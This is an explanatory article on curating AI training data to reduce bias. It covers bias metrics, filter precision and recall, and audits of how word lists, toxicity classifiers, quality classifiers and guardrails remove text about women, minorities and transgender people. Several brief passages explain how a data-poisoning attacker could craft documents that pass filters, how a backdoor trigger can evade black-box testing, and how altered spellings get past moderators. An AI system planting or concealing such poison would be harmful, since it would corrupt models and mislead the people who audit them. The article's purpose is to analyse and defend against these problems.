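# Curating training data to reduce bias, and why poisoned data is hard to detect

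## How models learn from data, and what curating it means

In machine learning, data curation means choosing what a model learns from. Developers filter documents out of a training set, delete repeated copies, change how often each kind of text appears in training, and sometimes rewrite the text. Most of this work aims to make the model more capable, but some aims to make it less biased, meaning less skewed in how it portrays or treats groups of people. The same operations look like a natural defence against data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants or alters training data to make the finished model behave as they want. Whether curation can reduce bias or defend against poisoning depends on how training turns data into behaviour.

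### From examples to weights

A conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote. Nearly all current AI systems instead rely on neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training is the search for good weights. The model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats many times across the whole training set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of general-purpose AI, stresses that the patterns inside such a model emerge from this process and that nobody codes them by hand.

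A small case shows why the result mirrors the data. Suppose a firm wants a program to score job applicants, and has records of 200 past applicants with equal qualifications. Half of the CVs mention a women's club or college. Managers hired 20 of the 100 applicants whose CVs had such a mention, and 40 of the 100 whose CVs had none. The model must output a probability *p* that the managers would hire a given applicant. The usual measure of error, called cross-entropy, adds −ln *p* for each applicant the managers hired and −ln(1 − *p*) for each one they turned down. For the CVs that mention a women's club or college, the total error is

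L(*p*) = −20 ln *p* − 80 ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest where −20/*p* + 80/(1 − *p*) = 0, that is, at *p* = 0.2. For the other CVs the same sum gives 0.4. So training that works perfectly yields a model that rates one set of equally qualified people at half the score of the other. The error measure has no term for whether the managers judged fairly, and a fairer pair of scores would count as a worse prediction. Deleting the applicants' sex from the records would change nothing, because the mention of the club carries the same information. (Real models do not match every frequency in their data this exactly. They smooth over rare cases and can exaggerate common ones.)

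Amazon seems to have built something close to this. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on five people familiar with the project, which began in 2014 and rated candidates from one to five stars. The tool had learned from CVs the company received over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, reports that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges. Goodman considers it "virtually guaranteed" that software looking for CVs like the old ones will reproduce the existing workforce. The public account relies on anonymous insiders rather than an inspection of the tool, but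 they describe the same mechanism as the sum above.

Language models learn from text in the same way. Their basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The best prediction after "the nurse said that" depends on how often "she" and "he" follow such phrases in the training text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes most of modern AI as harnessing the results of training a predictor on a very large body of data, and calls this training a "less interpretable process" than designing software piece by piece.

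### Two stages of training, and a corpus nobody can read

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus and acquires its general knowledge of language and the world. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves, for example whether it answers a question, refuses it or works through it step by step. In supervised fine-tuning, one of the main methods, the model learns from chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. The scores come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as running code the model wrote.

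Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers released the data along with the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the 7-billion-weight version and 45 billion for the family's post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. For the 32-billion-weight version, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that pretraining took roughly 47 days, including a short intermediate phase on specialised material, and post-training took 9 days.

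Post-training can, however, account for a large share of the computing used to train a model. The company Reflection pretrained its open-weight model Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then spent another four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips of the same type, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model generated over 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning. Because the model itself produces the text at this stage, the developer mostly curates the set of tasks and the rule for scoring them.

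No person could read a pretraining corpus. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* estimates from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute. At that pace, someone reading eight hours a day would need more than 100,000 years to finish Olmo 3's pretraining text, counting a token as three quarters of a word. The corpus behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is over five times larger, at more than 32 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. People can write the rules for curation and check samples of the result, but programs have to make nearly every individual decision.

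### The operations

Those decisions are of five kinds:

- Filtering discards documents that fail some test, such as a list of banned sites, a minimum length, or a score from a classifier (a small model that sorts documents into categories).
- Removing duplicates leaves one copy, or a few, of text that occurs many times.
- Reweighting changes how often the model sees each kind of document, without changing the documents.
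- Balancing adjusts the data until chosen groups or topics reach a target share, for instance equal numbers of male and female doctors.
- Rewriting has a language model rephrase documents before training, to clean them up or to alter what they convey.

Ettinger and colleagues documented how several of these fit together. They began with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam and adult sites, length, odd symbols, internal repetition and language cut that by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages within the remaining pages, leaving 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted these by topic and quality into 480 bins. To decide how much to take from each topic, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and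 chose the mixture with the best predicted result. They then repeated better-quality text more often. About one in eighty of the original web documents contributed to the final training mix.

The goal throughout was good performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and answering questions. A pipeline like this also unintentionally changes whose writing the model learns from, so any effect on bias is a by-product.

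Rewriting came into use at scale more recently. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports better overall performance from mixing rewritten and original web text in equal parts. Replacing the original text entirely is riskier. In the experiments of *DataOrchestra* (2026), two earlier rewriting methods did poorly when the model was trained only on their output, and mixing raw text back in helped if the raw text was good. Model-written text tends to be less varied than human-written text. DeepSeek filters auto-generated and templated pages out of its web data for a similar reason.

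### How good is a filter?

Three numbers describe how well a filter does its job. Take 100 documents, of which 10 are bad in whatever sense the filter is meant to catch, and let the filter flag 12:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad documents | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good documents | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad documents that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are bad, 8 of 12, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of good documents that the filter flags, 4 of 90, or about 4.4%. A developer can usually raise recall by flagging more documents, but will lose more good documents as a result.

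Precision also depends on how common the bad documents are. Suppose the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, is run on a million documents of which only 100 are bad. It catches 80 of them and wrongly flags about 44,000 good ones, so fewer than one flagged document in 500 is bad. On a pool of 9.7 billion documents, a false positive rate of 4.4% means discarding more than 400 million good ones. A filter that performs acceptably on a test set where a tenth of the items are bad may be nearly useless for finding something rare.

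### What can be seen in the finished model

Someone who suspects a problem can also examine the trained model, and what they can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs. With white-box access, they can also read its weights and its internal activity as it runs, and can train it further. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out these categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and argue that querying alone cannot give a full picture, because there are far too many possible inputs. Beam, for example, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^51 different inputs of only ten tokens. A tester has to guess which ones matter, so if a model has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition an attacker chose, the tester may never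 trigger it.

White-box access is better because it allows stronger tests, which Casper and colleagues list. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it typically does not include the training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may therefore have all its weights but no training data to search.

The other gap is opacity. Anyone with a model's weights can read them, but cannot state what they compute in terms that a person could check. If an Amazon engineer had written a rule that takes off a star for the word "women's", a colleague could have found the line and deleted it. In a trained network, the same penalty may be spread over a great many weights, each of which also affects other things. Beam has 501 billion weights, and no single one shows what the model will do.

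### The argument for curation

Opacity is much of the reason that the data look like the better place to intervene. Documents are at least in a language people read. The case for working on them, whether against bias or against poison, comes down to an argument with three premises:

1. The behaviour comes from the data.
2. People, or programs they build, can recognise the data responsible.
3. Removing or reweighting those data removes the behaviour at acceptable cost.

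All three premises have to hold. The hiring example strongly supports the first, though in reinforcement learning the scoring rule also shapes behaviour, so a developer could clean every document and still leave a bad rule in place. The example raises a problem for the second premise, because each of the 200 records is a true account of what the managers did. The skew lies in the proportions, so a filter has no bad document to find. Reweighting might still help, but only if someone has already noticed which proportions are wrong.

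The third premise, about what is lost by discarding data, is doubtful even without considering bias or poison. Reflection's team found that a widely used set of quality filters would have removed 80–88% of the text from the technical web pages they had chosen for Beam. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether quality filters help at all when computing power is plentiful. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, then trained models of many sizes on the sample and on each version. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did better on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over the data. They project that training on an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, far more than the largest training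 runs in Epoch AI's list. They measured how well models predict text, so the result does not show that filtering is pointless against bias, but it does suggest that discarding data hurts performance more as models grow.

With bias, there is usually no opponent trying to make the three premises fail, since hardly anyone writes a biased sentence to get it past a filter. The patterns that matter are also usually common enough to show up in counts. A poisoning attacker does want the premises to fail, and can study the filters, write documents that pass them, and keep the number small. Mohri and colleagues note that one could construct harmful data, such as false content that looks just like high-quality text, though they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. A filter's recall on ordinary web text is weak evidence of how well it catches poison, because the attacker chooses which documents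 the filter has to classify.

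## What bias in data is, and how much of it reaches the model

A developer who wants to make training data less biased has to say which quantity should change. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines two such quantities for CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images to score how well text fits a picture. The same formulas work for any data in which one can tell who belongs to which group.

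### Two measures of skew

Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. Let *s*ₖ be 1 when an example belongs to group *k* and 0 when it does not, let πₖ be the target for that group, and let E stand for the average over the data. Then

representation bias = max over *k* of |πₖ − E[*s*ₖ]|.

Association bias is a difference in how often an attribute, such as an occupation, goes with one group and not another. With *y*ᵣ equal to 1 when an example has attribute *r*,

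association bias = max over *k* and *r* of |E[*y*ᵣ | *s*ₖ = 1] − E[*y*ᵣ | *s*ₖ = 0]|.

Take 1,000 images that each show one person:

| | Engineers | Nurses | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 60 | 320 | 400 |
| Men | 120 | 30 | 450 | 600 |
| Total | 140 | 90 | 770 | 1,000 |

Women make up 40% of the images and the target is 50%, so the representation bias is 0.10. Engineers make up 5% of the women and 20% of the men, a gap of 0.15. The gap for nurses is 0.10. The association bias is the larger of the two gaps, 0.15.

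A developer can remove one bias and leave the other unchanged. If the developer shows the model each image of a woman one and a half times as often, women make up half of the images shown and the representation bias falls to zero, but 5% of the women and 20% of the men are still engineers.

The association formula gives a small gap for any rare occupation, even one held only by men. If two of the men in the "other" column are carpenters and none of the women are, the gap for carpenters is 2/600, or about 0.003. Studies of occupations therefore often report the share of women within each occupation, which is 14% for the engineers here.

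Both formulas also apply to a trained model, with its average outputs in place of the counts. One can then measure how closely the model's skew follows the skew in its data.

### Skews that counting groups does not reveal

Even a perfectly balanced dataset can teach a model something unfair if errors in its labels favour some groups over others. This is called label bias, and it arises when skewed human judgements, or skewed substitutes for what the developer wanted to measure, are recorded as the truth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a health-care system that used patients' costs to measure their need for care. If one group receives less treatment for the same illness, its members' care costs less, so they appear healthier than they are. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds the same flaw in tools that predict reoffending,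 because they learn from rearrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool that predicts rearrest accurately will overstate that group's risk of reoffending.

Whether a record has label bias depends on what the developer takes it to mean. In the hiring example, the records accurately show which applicants the managers turned down. But a firm that uses the model to find good candidates is treating a rejection as proof that the applicant was weak, which may not have been true.

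Having too little data about a group causes a different problem. Training minimises the total error, so a group that supplies 2% of the examples has little influence on the model, which may do badly on that group without having learned any stereotype. The standard example, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also covers, is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes how too little data on English learners can lead an automated marking system to give them undeserved low scores too often, while other pupils get more of the undeserved high scores.

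Different kinds of bias need different remedies. More photographs of darker-skinned women should help a face classifier, but more hiring records from the same managers would only add examples of their preferences. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes faulty data collection, which better methods can often repair, from accurate records of an industry that promoted men over women, where the remedy becomes a political matter.

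### Choosing the target

Suppose that 14% of the engineers in some country are women, and that a developer gathers images of engineers with the same share of women. The representation bias among engineers is zero if the target is 14%, but 0.36 if the target is one half. The association formula has a fixed target, since it gives zero only when every occupation is equally common in every group. Data that match the labour force perfectly will therefore show association bias in any country where men and women tend to do different jobs.

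The same model can look biased in opposite directions depending on the target. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of Olmo 3 write 9,600 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics for 2025 would suggest. It therefore favours women if the target is to match the workforce, but gender still depended heavily on occupation, which is a bias if the two are meant to be independent. The odds of a female carpenter were less than a hundredth of the odds of a female artist. The paper uses the labour statistics as a point of reference, not as a target.

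Either choice can be reasonable. A program that estimates how many women's changing rooms a building site needs should use realistic numbers. It is much less clear that a program drawing an engineer for a school textbook should. There are also some associations that nobody wants to remove. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that a model made blind to gender might fail to tell "father" from "mother" in a caption. They leave the target, π, open because the right one depends on the context, and they do not try to settle which associations are acceptable. A statistician can measure the distance from a target, but choosing the target means deciding what the system is for and how it should treat people.

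### Two criteria that conflict

People who agree that a system should treat two groups equally may still disagree about what to equalise. The best-known dispute was over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica objected that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for either group.

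Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and that no adjustment of the tool would satisfy both sides. In the terms of the previous section, ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was comparing precision. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

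In the county that ProPublica studied, the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Imagine 1,000 people from each group, and a tool with 60% precision and 60% recall for both:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Rated high-risk | 510 | 390 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
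| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 41.6% | 25.6% |

Changing the precision or the recall for one group could equalise the false positive rates, but precision or recall would then differ between the groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never wrongly flags anyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result for a third criterion, that both groups should have the same average score. If the base rates differ, the average scores cannot be equal while a given score means the same risk in each group.

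Curating the training data does not avoid the problem, because the problem depends on the base rates among the people the tool will judge. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% could also be label bias, since the records count rearrests.

### How closely models follow their data

The case for curation assumes that a model's behaviour comes from its data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this so far for gender bias. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, and have used a larger collection of the same kind to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts.

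To find out who appears in the images, the team ran a detection program that drew 277 million boxes around people. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, because automatic gender labels on boxes that small did not reliably match human ones, and kept 199.9 million. Three existing models then labelled perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes. The team took 100,000 examples from the boxes that all three models gave the same label and used them to train a small classifier, which labelled the rest. They built a classifier for perceived race or ethnicity in much the same way, except that the caption for each training example also had to contain a matching keyword, such as the name of a country.

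On two existing datasets, the classifier's gender labels matched human labels in 95% and 90% of cases. Race was harder to label. Two people labelled 648 images, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between them and the classifier. The classifier therefore did about as well as a second person would have, but people often disagree about what race someone in a photograph appears to be, and that uncertainty affects every racial statistic in the audit.

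About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women; the rest were unclear or mixed. Men made up 55% of the clear cases, a representation bias of only 0.05 against a target of one half. Some associations were far stronger. In images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high.

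The team then compared data and models word by word. For each of 2,261 terms for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they computed the share of women in the images captioned with it. For CLIP, they measured how much better the term fitted pictures of women than pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated up to 500 pictures per term and counted the women. A linear fit between the data and model figures explained 57–71% of the variance in CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and 63–64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) also found that the choice of pretraining data predicts bias across many CLIP models.

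Girrbach and colleagues report that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This figure describes differences between words, so it doesn't mean that removing the skewed images would remove 60–70% of the bias. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three occupations, and in 10%, 30% and 50% of the images a model generates. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, even though the share of women is 20 points lower in the generated images for every occupation. Something like this may be happening in Stable Diffusion, which produced mostly men for many words whose training images showed mostly women.

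A correlation also doesn't identify the cause. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a version of CLIP whose training data OpenAI never released, and some of its bias may come from that data. Even then, the correlation could be strong, because large samples of the web tend to resemble each other. When the team labelled the people in another web dataset of 12 million images, they found a similar mix.

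Changing the data and training again gives better evidence of cause. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for short stretches of the training of Olmo 2, an earlier language model from the makers of Olmo 3. In documents that mentioned professions on which the model was biased, they replaced "he" with "she" or the reverse. After retraining, the model relied less on stereotypes when working out which person a pronoun referred to. Some of the bias remained, and the researchers stress that they had not isolated the only cause of the bias.

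Several things could explain the variation that the straight line doesn't. Errors in the labels weaken the fit. The relation may be curved, though fitting a curve explained only one to three percentage points more of the variance. A model can also learn associations indirectly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that a model could link pilots to men even if half the pilots in its data were women, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. Girrbach and colleagues think that modelling such indirect links is the most promising next step. Their fit was poor for crime words and personality traits taken separately, and their results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

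### Bias amplification

The remainder may also include bias amplification, in which a model shows a stronger skew than the data it learned from. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure it for a given occupation as

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of those the model draws, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. This is puzzling at first sight, since training rewards a model for matching its data.

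Researchers tested Stable Diffusion on 62 occupations, using four prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They compared these with 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. The model appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 points on average.

Much of this came from comparing captions and prompts that were worded differently. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Of the training images of female mechanics, 68% had captions with a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts had no gender words, so it is fairer to compare them with captions that had none either. In the training images with such captions, 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated images.

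Average amplification shrank as the team brought the two kinds of text closer together:

| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification, because a caption that says "female mechanic" tells the model which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the same test gave 2.05 points. Amplification also depended heavily on the prompt. Under the strictest comparison that kept the original prompts, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", so some of the amplification is still unexplained.

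This doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it does mean that developers should check the share of women among pictures captioned only "engineer", as well as the overall share. Adding enough pictures captioned "female engineer" would bring the overall share to one half but leave the pictures captioned only "engineer" as skewed as before. The dataset would then pass a check of the totals, but a model trained on it might still produce mostly men.

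Other studies use "amplification" for a skew stronger than the one in the real world, rather than the one in the training data. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that language models amplified between 15% and 44% of the real-world effects it examined, depending on the model. A model could do that by faithfully copying text that exaggerates those effects.

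The way people use a model can make its output more biased than its training data. If three quarters of the engineers in the data are men, a model that has learned this exactly will produce men three quarters of the time when it samples from its probabilities, and every time when it must give its single best guess. Image generators have settings with comparable effects. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the procedure that turns noise into a picture alters the amount of bias without any retraining.

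In some cases the obvious counts fail altogether. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) looked at models that translate speech and must choose a gender for certain words. The models reflected the overall surplus of masculine forms in their training data, but they did not closely follow which gender each word usually had. In Olmo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers more than doubled the odds that the model would make a worker a woman, and that the odds had tripled by the end of post-training. Yet the fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and mostly associated the occupations with men. Those examples may well have caused the first part of the shift, by some route that nobody has yet thought to count. (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) is one of several attempts to follow bias from stage to stage, which a later section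 takes up.)

A developer therefore cannot yet work out which data would produce a desired set of outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models change during training, describes current practice as trial and error, in which people measure the bias of a finished model, adjust the data or the training, and measure again.

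## What filters remove, and whose text goes with it

Developers who want less harmful text in a training set usually start by filtering it. The common filters flag sexual, hateful or badly written pages, and none measures representation bias or association bias. Filtering still changes who appears in the data, because the filters flag text by or about some people more often.

### How a filter decides

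Suppose a school's website says, "If you have questions about sex, you can talk to the school nurse in private." Four kinds of filter would treat this harmless sentence differently.

A word blocklist is the simplest kind of filter. A program compares every word on a page with a list, and discards the whole page if one matches. Google used such a list for C4, a corpus of web text built to train its T5 language models. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It contains "sex", so the filter would remove the nurse's entire page.

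A list of blocked sites filters pages by their address alone. Penedo and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, chose this method because word lists discard medical and legal pages, and classifiers can discard too much writing by minorities. Their program rejects any address that is on a list of 4.6 million domains or contains a plainly pornographic term. Milder words such as "sex" count only if two of them appear, so the nurse's page would survive even at an address that included "sex-education". It might not have survived on a blog, because the original list blocked some popular blogging platforms, along with pop-culture news sites. The team discovered this when they ran the list over 832 million pages. Fewer than 100 domains were listed by mistake, but they made up a significant part of what the list removed, so the team took them off. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented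 Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which uses a list from the same source, explains that schools normally use these lists to control internet access. That may be why about 4.5 million of the entries are adult sites and only 390 fall under the heading that covers hate and racism.

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two for Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus, using a public collection of online comments. One detects hate and the other detects sexual or obscene text. Each gives a sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes sentences that score above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. If the word "sex" gave the nurse's sentence a score of 0.01, the filter would keep it at 0.4 and remove it at 0.0004. Small models trained on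 the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but the team chose 0.4 because they needed the text.

Quality classifiers are trained to distinguish a set of reference texts from ordinary web pages, and they keep the pages most like the reference. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Their good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and their bad examples were a random sample of Common Crawl. They then scored articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Pieces containing "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and pieces twice as long scored 9 points higher. The nurse's sentence is short and uses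 "you", so it would probably score badly for reasons that have nothing to do with sex.

The same classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track how factually reliable a news source was or whether a work had won a literary prize. It comes closer to measuring how much a text resembles professional writing, and access to that style depends partly on money.

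### What C4's word list threw away

C4 is the best-documented case because researchers can compare it with a version made without the word list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Some of those may have been hateful or obscene, which the list was also meant to catch, so its precision was probably somewhat higher than 31%.

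The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" ones were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

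Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page with a program trained on tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, though other papers often cite them as proof that word lists silence minorities. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read texts from C4 that the same program had labelled as their dialect. Where the program gave a probability of 50–60%, the readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts. Where it gave at least 90%, they found them in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the 42% must be such pages, though nobody knows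 how many.

The problem also affects a newer result in the same paper. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. But they picked the test texts with the dialect program, at a confidence level where fewer than a third of the C4 texts had passed the human check. The filters may be removing texts in the dialect, or song titles and spam that the program mistook for it.

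C4's list also missed a lot of inappropriate text. Readers judged 29% of the remaining texts in the dialect inappropriate for a language model to produce, though they agreed only slightly about which ones. Many of those texts contained listed words with a letter changed or replaced by an asterisk. People write that way to get past moderators or to be polite, and an attacker could do the same to get past a curator.

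### Seven filters and 128,000 mentions of people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports, covering models up to about the end of 2024, to find out how developers remove harmful text. Besides the four methods above, some developers used only trusted sources, collected pages that web users had recommended, involved people directly in building the dataset, or referred to an internal safety policy. For ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no method mentioned. Developers disclosed more a few years earlier, and their attention has since moved to post-training. Outsiders can therefore test published filters, but usually not the ones behind the most widely used models.

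The researchers tested seven published filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database, which gave an average of 128,025 mentions per sample. They sorted these mentions by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

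| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's type of toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
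| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-recommended pages as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The direction of the skew depends on the filter. Word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, while the two quality classifiers, which remove the most text, do the opposite. The quality classifiers' effect is much larger. Before filtering, women account for 21.5% of mentions. Based on the percentages in the table, C4's word list would lower that share to 21.2%, and the quality classifier in the last row would raise it to 24.7%.

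Word lists remove more mentions of women partly because the lists work as intended. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it is not among the top five in the unfiltered text. Other matches are mistakes. For example, "married to" was among the phrases that most often triggered the Hatebase list. The study does not establish why the quality classifiers remove more mentions of men. These classifiers are also no substitute for a toxicity filter, since the one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful.

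These counts cover only people famous enough to have a database entry, and they measure who is written about rather than who is writing. A filter could keep every mention of famous women and still discard most of what women post online.

### Do different systems agree?

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published an audit that added guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The team ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned gender or a region of the world. These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged, for mentions of transgender people and of cisgender people (those who are not transgender):

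| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT (toxicity classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail, Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail, Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but only one of the four filters did. The rates are so high because the team calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, which also makes the groups hard to compare. For example, C4's list could flag 100 sentences about each group, while the other filters flag 100 different sentences about cisgender people but only 30 about transgender people. The list's rate would then be 50% for cisgender mentions and 77% for transgender mentions, although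 it treated them identically. The guardrails tend to flag the same sentences as C4's list, so their rates could be skewed in the same way. The description of the sample also seems to be incomplete, because the four filter rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, and they would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had at least one flag. A fair test would start from all sentences that mention each group.

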